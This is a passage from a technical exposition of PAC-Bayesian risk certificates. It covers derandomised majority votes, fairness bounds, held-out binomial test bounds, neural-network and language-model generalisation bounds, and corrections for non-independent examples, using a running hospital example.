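Both penalties have exact formulas for Dirichlet distributions, but the Rényi divergence is finite only if every posterior parameter exceeds $(\lambda-1)/\lambda$ times the corresponding prior parameter. At $\lambda=1.5$ this fraction is one third, so training must keep even an unwanted voter's parameter above a third of its prior value.

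### Redrawing and averaging

About one draw in fifteen from the hospital's posterior puts more than half of the weight on a single voter. Suppose A gets 0.55, B 0.25 and C 0.18. The vote then always matches A's prediction and is wrong on 950 patients in the sample. Its certificate is 11.5%, so the hospital will be tempted to draw again.

If the hospital keeps drawing until the vote looks good, it loses the guarantee. Each draw can produce a false certificate with probability up to $\delta$, and a hospital that searches for low certificates may be selecting false ones. After 20 undeclared draws at $\delta=0.05$, the theorem no longer gives any confidence in the certificate the hospital keeps, and that certificate doesn't show how many draws were made.

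A hospital that wants to choose among several draws can declare the number of draws in advance and divide $\delta$ by it. With ten draws, this adds $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ to the numerator of the density-ratio bound and raises the limit from 7.8% to 7.9%. The hospital can then keep any of the ten votes, each with its own certificate. An auditor can prevent undeclared draws by supplying the random seed only after the hospital has filed the prior, the training procedure and the posterior.

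Installing the vote with the average weights breaks the guarantee in a different way, because the hospital did not draw that vote. Under a Dirichlet posterior, the chance of drawing exactly those weights is zero. Zantedeschi and colleagues show that the average-weight vote's risk is at most twice that of the randomised vote. If the average-weight vote is wrong for a patient, classifiers holding at least half of the average weight are wrong, so a randomly drawn vote is wrong with probability at least one half. Doubling the randomised vote's limit gives a limit of about 16.4% for the average-weight vote.

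The partition bound gives a better certificate for the same vote. Any group of voters with at least half of the average weight holds at least 64.6% of it, so whenever this vote errs, about 95% of the drawn votes err too. The certificate is therefore about $8.2\%/0.95$, or 8.6%, which is less than one percentage point above the 7.8% for the drawn vote. The hospital could install this vote without depending on a lucky draw. The partition certificate would be much weaker if the voters could be split into two groups with almost equal average weight.

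### Experiments with drawn votes

Bastian and colleagues tested both single-draw bounds on 15 data sets. For the nine with two labels, the voters were decision stumps with ten evenly spaced thresholds per measurement, fixed without the training data. For the six with more labels, they trained forests and used cross-bounding. They set aside 20% of each data set for testing, repeated every experiment ten times and used $\delta=0.05$. They trained each method's vote by minimising that method's own bound with a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, but computed the final certificates from actual errors.

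Each pair in the table gives the average certificate, then the average test error. The column for new weights uses the closed form of Zantedeschi and colleagues.

| Data | Factor-two | New weights each time | One draw, density ratio | One draw, Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 12.3% / 4.6% | 4.7% / 1.3% | 6.0% / 1.9% | 6.6% / 2.0% |
| SVMGuide1 | 17.8% / 6.3% | 9.3% / 5.1% | 9.8% / 5.4% | 12.4% / 6.8% |
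| Haberman (surgery survival) | 75.7% / 25.5% | 42.2% / 26.7% | 51.5% / 26.8% | 54.8% / 28.6% |
| Splice (DNA) | 54.7% / 22.3% | 32.1% / 14.4% | 29.3% / 10.1% | 31.7% / 10.6% |
| Adult (census records) | 46.9% / 22.1% | 24.8% / 22.3% | 26.8% / 24.1% | 27.3% / 24.1% |
| Sensorless (motor signals) | 2.2% / 0.7% | 0.55% / 0.23% | 0.58% / 0.22% | 0.82% / 0.23% |
| MNIST (digits) | 47.2% / 22.4% | 15.9% / 14.9% | 16.0% / 14.8% | 16.6% / 14.8% |
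| Protein | 112.6% / 54.4% | 59.0% / 54.8% | 59.2% / 55.4% | 60.3% / 55.0% |

The density-ratio certificate was lower than the Rényi certificate on all 15 data sets, as the theory suggests. The randomised vote had the lowest certificate on every data set except Splice. The Splice result is weak evidence for the single draw, because the randomised vote's certificates there had a standard deviation of 22.7 percentage points over the ten runs, and one or two failed runs could have raised their average.

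Bastian and colleagues describe the loss from fixing one vote as very limited. This holds on the large data sets, where the density-ratio certificate is usually within a few tenths of a point of the randomised one, but on Haberman, which has only 306 records, the difference is 9 points.

The factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds gave much higher certificates throughout. All three exceeded 100% on Protein, and the second-order bound also did so on Haberman and on a set of tic-tac-toe positions. But a low certificate again did not guarantee a useful vote. On Adult, both kinds of drawn vote erred on 24.07% of the test records in every run, the same rate as a classifier that always predicts the more common class. The vote trained with the binomial bound erred on 16.2%, but its certificate was 41.0%.

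The paper does not compare its certificates with the partition bound, although Leblanc and Germain co-wrote it. On Adult, SVMGuide1 and Mushroom, the factor-two certificates from Leblanc and Germain's own experiments nearly match those in the table, which suggests similar set-ups. Their partition certificates were 23.2%, 8.7% and 6.1%, against 26.8%, 9.8% and 6.0% for the density ratio. Neither method is clearly better on these three datasets, but the drawn vote was much more accurate on Mushroom, with a test error of 1.9% compared with 4.8%. The MNIST results can't be compared this way because the two papers' votes differ too much in accuracy.

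Training with the Rényi bound was faster than training the randomised vote on every data set. On Adult it took 438 seconds on average, compared with 1,795 for the closed form and 1,159 for a version that estimates the risk from ten draws at each step. Training for a single vote needs only one draw per step.

The density-ratio bound's running time was less predictable. Bastian and colleagues name three data sets on which it was the slowest of these four methods. On one of them, Mushroom, it took 455 seconds, compared with 129 for the Rényi bound. Their detailed results show that it was also slower than the ten-draw version on four other data sets, though by less than 10%.

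### Voters trained on the certified data

For the data sets with more than two labels, the certificates in the table do not apply to a single vote. Cross-bounding produces two votes, one certified on each half of the data. Bastian and colleagues bound a weighted average of the two risks, with equal weights in their experiments:

$$\tfrac12R(\mathrm{MV}_{\theta_1})+\tfrac12R(\mathrm{MV}_{\theta_2})\le B.$$

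One of the votes could have a risk of $2B$ if the other never erred. The 16.0% limit for MNIST therefore guarantees only that each vote errs on at most 32% of new images. An issuer could install both votes and choose between them at random for each image. $B$ would then be the right limit, but this would bring back the randomness the method was supposed to remove.

The proof bounds each vote's risk separately, with half of $\delta$ for each, and then averages the two bounds. An issuer who installs one of the votes can therefore give a better answer by reporting that vote's own bound, which will be close to $B$ if the two halves give similar results. Both bounds hold together with confidence $1-\delta$, so the issuer may choose the vote after seeing them. An auditor should ask for both bounds, because the average doesn't determine them.

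### Differences between groups

A randomised classifier can appear to treat two groups equally even if every classifier it might draw is unfair. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* gives an example with two classifiers. One errs on everybody in group $a$ and nobody in group $b$, and the other does the reverse. A randomised classifier that picks each with equal probability errs half the time in both groups. A hospital that draws one of them and keeps it will make all its errors in one group, so it has to check fairness on the classifier it installs.

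If $U$ and $L$ are upper and lower limits on each group's risk, the absolute difference between the two risks is at most

$$\max\{U_a-L_b,\;U_b-L_a\}.$$

With other choices of loss and population, the same bound covers several common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. Equal opportunity makes this comparison only among people whose true label is positive, and equalised odds makes it separately for each true label.

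For a fixed vote, the paper gets both limits from the identity behind the partition bound. With the original weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the lower limit is

$$\frac{\underline R-0.40}{0.60},$$

where $\underline R$ is a lower limit on the randomised classifier's risk in the group. This is negative unless $\underline R$ exceeds 40%, so the certified difference is simply the larger of the two upper limits. For two groups of 5,000 patients, each with an empirical risk of 10% for the randomised classifier, it is about 20 percentage points. The Dirichlet posterior reduces it to about 10.

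The paper does not use single draws, on the grounds that a drawn model is still random. The density-ratio bound suits a hospital that accepts a drawn vote, because the binary KL divergence limits the true risk on both sides. The hospital can apply the bound to each group separately, using $\delta/2$ for each. If the drawn vote errs on 6% of each group's sample, its risk in each group lies between 3.9% and 8.6%, so the two risks differ by at most 4.7 percentage points.

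## Comparing the certificate with a held-out test

The hospital can also certify its vote without PAC-Bayesian theory. It fixes the weights, collects labelled examples from 2,000 new patients and counts the errors. Suppose the vote is wrong on 100 of them, or 5%, which fits the earlier counts of joint errors. With $\delta=0.05$, the upper limit on the vote's risk is 5.9%, compared with 19.2% from the partition bound for the same weights. An auditor should always compute the held-out limit, because it shows whether the PAC-Bayesian certificate adds anything.

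### Inverting the binomial tail

Once the hospital has fixed the vote, its error count on new patients follows a binomial distribution, as in the proof of the Seeger–Maurer bound. If the vote's risk is $r$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors on $m$ patients is the binomial tail

$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,r)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom mj r^j(1-r)^{m-j}.$$

The test set bound, as Langford states it, is the largest risk that the result does not make implausible:

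$$\overline r=\max\{r:\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,r)\ge\delta\}.$$

If the hospital's vote had a risk of 5.9%, it would make 100 or fewer errors in about one of every twenty batches of 2,000 patients. At any higher risk, 100 or fewer errors would be rarer.

The true risk exceeds the limit only when the error count is so low that its tail probability under the true risk is below $\delta$. By the definition of the tail, that happens with probability below $\delta$. For a classifier whose risk isn't too small, the failure probability is almost $\delta$, so Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight". *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) attributes this tightness partly to inverting the exact tail with a computer instead of approximating it.

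An approximation that needs no binomial sums is

$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\frac km\,\Big\|\,r\Big)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

It gives the hospital an upper limit of 6.3%. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit of 4.2%, and both limits hold at once with 90% confidence. With no errors, both forms give about $3/m$ at $\delta=0.05$, or 0.15% for 2,000 patients.

Many people instead estimate the error rate and add two standard deviations. Langford objects that the resulting interval can extend below 0 or above 1, and that it has zero width when the classifier makes no errors. The method assumes that error counts follow a bell curve, which is least accurate for classifiers with low error rates.

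### Where the difference comes from

Voter A, which errs on 950 of the 10,000 patients and needs no conversion, shows how much each part of a PAC-Bayesian bound costs.

| Calculation for voter A | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tail | A alone, chosen in advance | 10.0% |
| Exact binomial tail with $\delta/100$ | Any of the 100 voters | 10.5% |
| kl form with $\delta/100$ | Any of the 100 voters | 10.7% |
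| Seeger–Maurer bound | Any weighting of the 100 voters | 11.1% |

The second row is the Occam's Razor bound. It divides the failure probability $\delta$ among the classifiers, giving each classifier $h$ a share $\delta\pi(h)$. Langford proves that nobody can improve it much without extra information about the problem. The Seeger–Maurer bound is weaker for a single voter because it approximates the tail and includes the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still treats as an open question whether a PAC-Bayesian bound can be as tight as the Occam bound, and tries to close the gap with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory.

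For the hospital, covering every weighting of 100 voters raises the limit for A by only about one percentage point, but converting the randomised classifier's limit to one for the fixed vote raises it from 11.5% to 19.2%. Testing the fixed vote directly requires neither step, so even a small test gives a lower limit. With 10 errors on 200 patients, the limit is 8.3%.

The single-draw method from the last section reduces the conversion loss and gives 7.8%, which is much closer to the test's limit. But it needs 10,000 patients, and the hospital must install the vote it draws.

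### What a test costs

The hospital could have run a test without extra patients by setting aside 2,000 of its 10,000 before choosing the weights. Its voters were trained on older records, so only the weights would have become somewhat less precise. The loss would be greater for a hospital that also had to train its voters on these patients. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the examples withheld for testing would have reduced the true error rate from 50% to zero.

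A test also covers only a classifier that the hospital chose without seeing the test examples. The hospital can compare ten finished votes on the same 2,000 patients if it uses $\delta/10$ for each, which raises the limit for a vote with 100 errors from 5.9% to 6.4%. It can't search all possible weights this way. Frey and colleagues add that a developer who adjusts the algorithm after seeing the test result strictly needs a new test set.

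A PAC-Bayesian bound allows this search, can serve as the training objective, and requires no withheld examples. These advantages matter most when labelled examples are so scarce that withholding any would make the classifier much worse.

Some older evidence supports bounds of this kind on small samples. Langford trained decision trees on 13 data sets and compared a test on a held-out fifth of the data with an Occam bound that used all of it. He treated the training algorithm's sequence of choices as a description of the tree, and gave trees with shorter descriptions more prior weight. The Occam bound was never vacuous, and it was sometimes better than the held-out test on the smaller data sets.

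### Thirty examples

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* compares the two methods on samples of 30 and 60 examples. The tasks are artificial binary classification problems in which each input is one number and the pattern of labels varies randomly from task to task. The experimenters trained a separate learning algorithm for each bound on 80,000 such tasks to make that bound as low as possible. They then averaged each bound over 1,024 new tasks, with $\delta=0.1$.

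The best PAC-Bayesian bounds used 40% of the sample to set the prior, and they were slightly lower than any test bound in the kl form. But the exact binomial test bound was lower than all of them. It was also lowest with 40% of the sample used for training, which meant training on 12 of the 30 examples and testing on the other 18.

With one error on 18 test examples, the upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on the form of the bound. The exact limit is 20%, while the kl form gives 24%. The Seeger–Maurer bound gives 35%, even if the posterior equals the prior, which makes the KL divergence zero.

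The paper also proves that the usual method of proof can't fully close this gap. For any convex measure of distance between the two error rates, the expected bound can't be lower than the expected value of the Seeger–Maurer expression without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. When the posterior equals the prior, the expression without that term is the kl form of the test bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound.

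The held-out test gave the best guarantee, but with the 40% split, the classifiers trained for the test bound had about twice the true risk of those trained for the PAC-Bayesian bounds, because they had learned from only 12 examples. A buyer who needs the lowest guaranteed error rate would choose a classifier trained for the test bound. One who cares about the actual number of errors would choose a classifier trained for a PAC-Bayesian bound, but can't measure that number without more data.

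### Self-certified networks

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion on real data in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a classifier and to give a tight certificate for it. Their classifier is a probabilistic neural network, which draws a new value for each weight from that weight's own bell-shaped distribution every time it makes a prediction.

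They set the prior by training an ordinary network on between 50% and 80% of the data. They then trained the posterior on all the data and computed the bound on the part not used for the prior. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%. They repeated this on four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, after removing up to 98% of each at random.

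On the full data sets, the PAC-Bayesian and test bounds were similar. When at least 75% of the data was missing, the PAC-Bayesian bounds were clearly lower. For the two smallest data sets, Spambase (email) and Bioresponse (molecules), the test bounds reached 70% to 80%, while the PAC-Bayesian bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and 50% for Bioresponse.

Much of this advantage comes from the size of the test. After losing 98% of its examples, Spambase has 92 left, so a 10% test set has about nine. At the $\delta=0.035$ used in the experiment, even a perfect score on nine examples gives a limit of 31%. The PAC-Bayesian bound used 18 to 46 examples. If the ordinary network had been tested on 46 examples and made five errors, its limit would have been about 23%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with a 20% test set, but that set still has only 18 examples.

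An auditor would also want to see how they chose the split. They tried several and kept the one with the best certificate, so they must divide $\delta$ among all the splits they tried. This makes almost no difference for a large sample, but with 46 examples it can add a few percentage points to the risk bound.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier paper to the different data and training methods. The two results are compatible. With very few examples, holding out a tenth of the data for testing is a poor choice, and a PAC-Bayesian certificate can give a tighter bound than the test. The earlier experiment used the best split for the test, and the exact test gave a tighter bound than the certificate.

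The certificates in this experiment also cover only the randomised network, whereas the tests cover a fixed one. However, the two networks had similar error rates on the test data.

### Larger networks

Bounds for large neural networks were vacuous for many years. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published the first useful ones for networks with many more weights than training examples. They took a trained network, added random noise to its weights and adjusted the noise to minimise a PAC-Bayesian bound. On the task of telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bound on the randomised network's error was about 16%, while its error on test images was about 3%.

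*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) brought the limits much closer to the test errors, mainly by training the prior on part of the data. The next table gives results for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, trained with the objective $f_{\text{quad}}$. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Data and prior | Certificate | Test error, randomised network | Test error, fixed mean network |
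|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random prior | 21.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, prior from half the data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-10, prior from half the data | 21.7% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, prior from 70% of the data | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

On MNIST, the learned prior reduces the KL divergence from about 6,200 to a few units. But the prior network already errs on 1.04% of test images, the same as the final randomised network. Nearly all the learning came from the first half of the data, and the second half mostly served to check the result, as a test set would. If a fixed network erred on 1.27% of the 30,000 images in the second half, matching the randomised network's rate on the training data, an exact binomial test would certify it at about 1.4%, which is lower than 1.55% and needs no random predictions.

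The standard test sets lead to the same conclusion. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the full training sets misclassify 0.92% of the 10,000 test images for MNIST and 14.1% for CIFAR-10. At $\delta=0.035$, the exact limits are 1.1% and 14.8%. These limits are lower than the certificates in the table and apply to the fixed networks, but they require 10,000 additional labelled images. Dziugaite and co-workers wrote in 2021 that a test set would give tighter bounds for neural networks.

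The certificates may still be useful for choosing among networks. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST data, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, most consistently among the accurate networks. A developer can therefore tune the training without a separate validation set. Settings that change the prior require a share of $\delta$, but according to the paper, even 42 million combinations would add only $\ln(42\text{ million})/30{,}000$ to the right-hand side of the bound, which would raise the 1.55% to about 1.8%.

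As with votes, though, the network with the lowest certificate isn't always the most accurate. An objective that puts less weight on the KL divergence produced a mean network with a test error of only 0.82% on MNIST, but the certificate for its randomised version was 5.4%.

*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six data sets. *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026) introduces a way to minimise a bound directly on the 0-1 loss, without a smooth substitute. For networks fitted to CIFAR-10, it presents the first error-rate bounds that don't use a prior learned from the data. Such bounds are a harder test of the theory, because most of the learning can't happen in advance, when the prior is chosen.

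### Routes to one fixed network

A developer usually wants to install the mean network, which uses the average value of each weight. The factor-two bound doesn't apply to it in general, because averaging the weights of many networks is different from taking a vote among their predictions. A vote over the whole posterior would have an error bound of $2\times 1.55\%=3.1\%$ for the MNIST network, but it would require running many networks for each image. The developer could also draw one network from the posterior and certify it using the density ratio. When the prior is a trained network, though, it is simpler to test a fixed network on the data left out of the prior's training.

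Several methods avoid both the random draw and the withheld data.

**Margins.** A linear classifier predicts one label if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin $\gamma$ of a correctly classified example measures its distance from the boundary on a scale from 0 to 1, and errors have negative margins. Langford uses a normal prior centred at zero and a posterior shifted by a distance $\mu$ in the direction of the trained weights. The KL divergence is $\mu^2/2$, and the randomised classifier errs on an example with probability $\Phi(\mu\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

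Whenever the fixed classifier errs, $\mu\gamma$ is negative and the randomised one errs at least half the time, so the factor-two bound holds here. Suppose all 10,000 examples have a margin of 0.2. With $\mu=16$, the limit is 1.6% for the randomised classifier and 3.3% for the fixed one. With margins of 0.05, the shift has to be much larger, and the best limits are 13.5% and 27% respectively. The fixed classifier makes no errors on the sample in either case.

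In a deep network, a small change to the weights of one layer can grow through the later layers. Neyshabur and co-workers extended the margin argument to such networks in 2018 by bounding this growth by the product of the layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. If each of ten layers can double the change, the product is 1,024. The noise must then be about a thousand times smaller to leave the predictions unchanged, which makes the KL divergence about a million times larger. The resulting bounds are vacuous for ordinary networks.

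Trained networks usually amplify noise much less than the product of their layers' norms would allow. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) used this noise resilience to remove the product from the bound. They measured how much noise each layer tolerates on the training data and proved that this tolerance extends to new data, so a bound for the noisy network also covers the fixed one. Their bounds were still too large to certify a practical network. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* describes the available bounds for fixed networks of the kind it studies as "notoriously vacuous".

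**Deterministic gradient descent.** *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico et al., 2025) uses the random starting weights $\theta_0$ as the only source of randomness. Training then follows a fixed path from $\theta_0$ to the final weights $\theta_T$. The prior $P$ is the distribution of $\theta_0$, and the posterior is the resulting distribution of $\theta_T$. The bound is disintegrated, with $\theta_0$ as the single draw.

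Training usually draws nearby starting points closer together, which raises the density at the end of the path. If the weights move continuously down the slope of the training loss $L$, the logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\ln\frac{Q_S(\theta_T)}{P(\theta_T)}=\ln\frac{P(\theta_0)}{P(\theta_T)}+\int_0^T\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(\theta_t)\,dt.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L$ adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. The developer can compute this penalty for the actual training run, and the certificate covers the network that run produced. The developer may not keep restarting the training until it produces a good network, for the same reason that the hospital may not redraw its vote.

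This method removes the conversion, but the penalty can be large. Suppose training shrinks the distance between nearby starting points by a factor of ten in each of 10,000 directions. The integral is then about 23,000, and with 60,000 examples and no training errors, the limit is 32%. With 100,000 such directions, it is 98%. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, so a good limit requires training to leave distances nearly unchanged in most directions.

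**Compression.** The Occam bound covers a fixed network directly if the developer can describe the network briefly. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a code that represents networks as strings of bits, and gives a network described in $B$ bits the prior probability $2^{-B}$. The penalty is then $B\ln 2$. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, a network described in one kilobyte has an error limit of 9%, and one described in eight kilobytes has a limit of 53%. The developer therefore has to train the network in a form that compresses well, and has to install the compressed version because the certificate doesn't cover the original.

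### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the preceding text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so the bounds described so far don't apply to it directly.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in 2024, Lotfi and co-authors solve this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the smoothed probability is

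$$p'=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V},$$

so the loss can't exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. For about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, the maximum is 19 bits. They treat each document as one example and average the loss over its tokens. The compression bound then has the form

$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of the loss and $n$ is the number of documents.

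With nine million documents and a range of 19 bits, the second term is below 2 bits per token only if the model's description is smaller than 36 kilobytes. A model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, takes up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Lotfi and co-authors therefore trained a model of this size by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers, which determined the changes to all the weights, and then compressed that smaller set.

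The best bound was about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The bound on the error rate of the model's top guess was about 96%. These bounds are not vacuous, but they are far too weak for a buyer to judge how well the model predicts text. They apply to the compressed and smoothed model, on new documents from the same source as the training documents.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, a second 2024 paper by Lotfi and co-authors, counts tokens instead of documents. This makes $n$ far larger and allows less drastic compression, so the method gives non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. Successive tokens are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, sequences in which each change may depend on the earlier ones but has an expected value of zero given them.

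The bound therefore limits the model's average loss when the next token after each passage in the training text is drawn again from the process that produced the text. It doesn't cover passages that are absent from the training text, and a user's question is usually one of those.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) examines how such bounds change as models grow. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At four bits per weight, the penalty is then $4\ln 2/20\approx 0.14$ per token for a model of any size. In the bound above, this penalty would add 5 bits to the training loss.

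Finzi and co-authors replace the range $\Delta$ in the main term with a measure of how much the loss varies, which is much smaller. They find that both this variation and the accuracy lost by storing each weight with few bits fall as models grow. The bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss therefore shrinks with model size, even though the number of weights per token stays the same. This is useful evidence about why large models generalise, but the bound still covers next-token loss on passages from the training text.

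None of these bounds certifies a deployed assistant. Before release, developers usually train a language model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which changes the weights that the bound covered. Users' questions also come from a different distribution than the pretraining text. The bounded loss is an average over tokens, which gives little weight to the few words that make an answer false or dangerous. A model can predict text well and still give harmful instructions when asked.

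An auditor who wants to bound the rate of harmful answers has to define what counts as harmful and measure it directly. The auditor samples conversations at random from those the assistant will have in use, has someone grade the answers, and inverts the binomial tail to get an upper bound on the rate. If 3,000 independent conversations contain no harmful answer, the bound is 0.1% at $\delta=0.05$. The test is still valid if the assistant generates its answers randomly, because users get answers from the same random procedure. The bound depends on the graders' judgement of harm and applies only to the settings and kinds of conversation used in the test.

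## Checking whether the examples are independent

Every limit so far depends on the number of examples, and each example counts in full only if it is independent of the others. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 examples are images from 1,000 patients, ten each. If a voter misreads one image of an unusual tumour, it will probably misread some of the other nine, so the images provide less evidence than 10,000 independent examples would.

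### How dependence breaks the bound

The proof of the Seeger–Maurer bound requires the mean of $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))}$ to be at most $2\sqrt n$, which is 200 for the hospital's 10,000 images. Suppose that each patient's ten images are identical, and take a voter with a true risk of 10%. With 1,000 patients, the voter errs on every image with probability $10^{-1{,}000}$. The exponential then equals $10^{10{,}000}$, so this event alone adds $10^{9{,}000}$ to the mean. If all 10,000 images were independent, the same event would have probability $10^{-10{,}000}$ and add 1.

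When a fixed classifier with a risk of 10% is tested on 10,000 independent held-out images, the standard deviation of its error rate is 0.3 percentage points. If the 10,000 images are instead ten copies of one image from each of 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.95 points. An upper limit on the risk that assumes independent images and is designed to be false for 5% of samples is then false for about 30%.

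### Noticing dependence

No test can confirm independence, but an auditor can look for common violations.

- **Repeated patients or users.** Count the distinct people in the file. Ten thousand conversations with an assistant may come from a few hundred users.
- **Near-duplicates.** Search for images that are almost identical. A cropped or rescanned image may carry a new file name, or even a new patient number.
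- **Time series.** Check whether an error at one moment makes an error soon afterwards more likely.
- **Graph neighbours.** In a network of accounts or papers, compare how often linked examples are wrong together with how often random pairs are.

When images are grouped by patient, the auditor can compare a voter's error rates across patients. Voter B errs on 10% of the images. If its errors were independent, its error rates on patients with ten images each would have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 18 points, the variance is 3.6 times what it would be under independence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 between B's errors on two images of the same patient. B's overall error rate is then as uncertain as it would be with about 2,800 independent images.

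The hospital can't simply put 2,800 into the Seeger–Maurer bound, because the correlation is an estimate and differs between voters. The proof also requires an upper bound on an exponential mean, which the variance doesn't provide. In addition, the comparison finds only the groupings the auditor thinks to check, and the images may share a scanner or technician as well as a patient.

If a patient appears in both the older records and the certified file, the voters may have learned that patient's peculiarities, which would make them more accurate on the patient's new images than on a stranger's. The hospital should remove such patients from the certified file.

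### Counting patients instead of images

If the patients are independent of one another, the simplest repair is to make each patient one example. A voter's loss on a patient is the share of that patient's ten images it gets wrong. This is a number between 0 and 1, and Maurer's proof covers such losses. The empirical risk is still 10% and the KL divergence is still 3.52, but $n$ is now 1,000:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(10\%\,\big\|\,R(\rho)\big)\le\frac{3.52+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{1{,}000}}{0.05}}{1{,}000}\approx 0.0107.$$

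The limit on the randomised classifier rises from 11.5% to 14.9%. The conversions to a fixed vote don't themselves rely on independence, so they still apply with the new limit. The table assumes the same error rates as before.

| Certificate | 10,000 independent examples | 1,000 patients, ten images each |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised classifier | 11.5% | 14.9% |
| Fixed vote, factor-two bound | 23.0% | 29.9% |
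| Fixed vote, partition bound | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| One drawn vote, density ratio | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Held-out test, kl form | 6.3% | 9.7% |

The last row is for a test with 5% errors on 2,000 images, which now come from only 200 patients. A patient's average loss can be a fraction between 0 and 1, so the exact binomial tail no longer applies, but the kl form still does.

The 14.9% bound is valid whether a patient's ten images are copies or almost unrelated. If they are almost unrelated, the patients' averages have low variance, but the formula doesn't use this, so the bound is looser than necessary. A bound that accounts for the variance, such as the PAC-Bayes-Bennett inequality, could be tighter.

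When patients have different numbers of images, averaging the errors within each patient gives every patient equal weight. The certificate then bounds the error rate averaged over patients, which may differ from the error rate averaged over images.

The right unit also depends on where the hospital will use the software. Suppose the 1,000 patients come from 20 clinics. The patient can remain the unit if the software will be used on new patients at the same clinics, in the same proportions. If it will be used at new clinics drawn from the same population, the clinic is the unit and $n$ is 20. In that case, if the clinics' average error rate is 10%, the limit is 54%.

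### Dependency graphs

Examples can depend on each other without falling into separate groups. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, handle these more general patterns with a dependency graph, which has one point per example and a line between any two examples that may depend on each other. Every set of examples with no lines between them must be jointly independent, which is a stronger condition than independence between each pair.

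The bound requires dividing the file into such independent sets. For the hospital, one set can contain every patient's first image, another every patient's second image, and so on, making ten sets of 1,000. The smallest possible number of sets is the chromatic number of the graph. A refinement lets the sets overlap and gives each a weight, so that the weights of the sets containing any one example add up to one. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional chromatic number $\chi^*$. For five examples in a ring, each dependent on its two neighbours, the chromatic number is 3 but $\chi^*$ is 2.5.

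With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior then satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\rho)\,\big\|\,R(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\chi^*}{n}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{n+\chi^*}{\delta\chi^*}\right).$$

The examples must still share one distribution. The i.i.d. argument works within each set, and it extends to the weighted average over the sets because the exponential and the binary KL are convex. The ratio $n/\chi^*$ acts as an effective sample size. For the hospital it is $10{,}000/10=1{,}000$, and the limit is 15.6%, slightly above 14.9% only because the bound uses an older and larger logarithmic term.

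Computing $\chi^*$ is NP-hard for general graphs, but any upper bound on it gives a valid certificate. One such bound is the largest number of edges at any vertex, plus one. An issuer who knows from the records which examples can be related therefore needs no other information about the process.

The method's weakness is that the most crowded part of the graph determines the result. Suppose 980 patients have ten images each and one has 200. Then $\chi^*$ is 200, the effective sample size is 50, and the limit is 39%. The hospital can avoid this by dropping 190 of that patient's images, provided it chooses them without looking at the voters' errors.

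Ralaivola and colleagues also apply the method to ranking, where each example is a pair of samples. A common measure of a diagnostic score is how often it ranks a malignant sample above a benign one. For example, 3,333 malignant and 6,667 benign samples form 22 million pairs, but pairs that share a sample are dependent, so the effective sample size is only 3,333.

### Sequences with a constant expected loss

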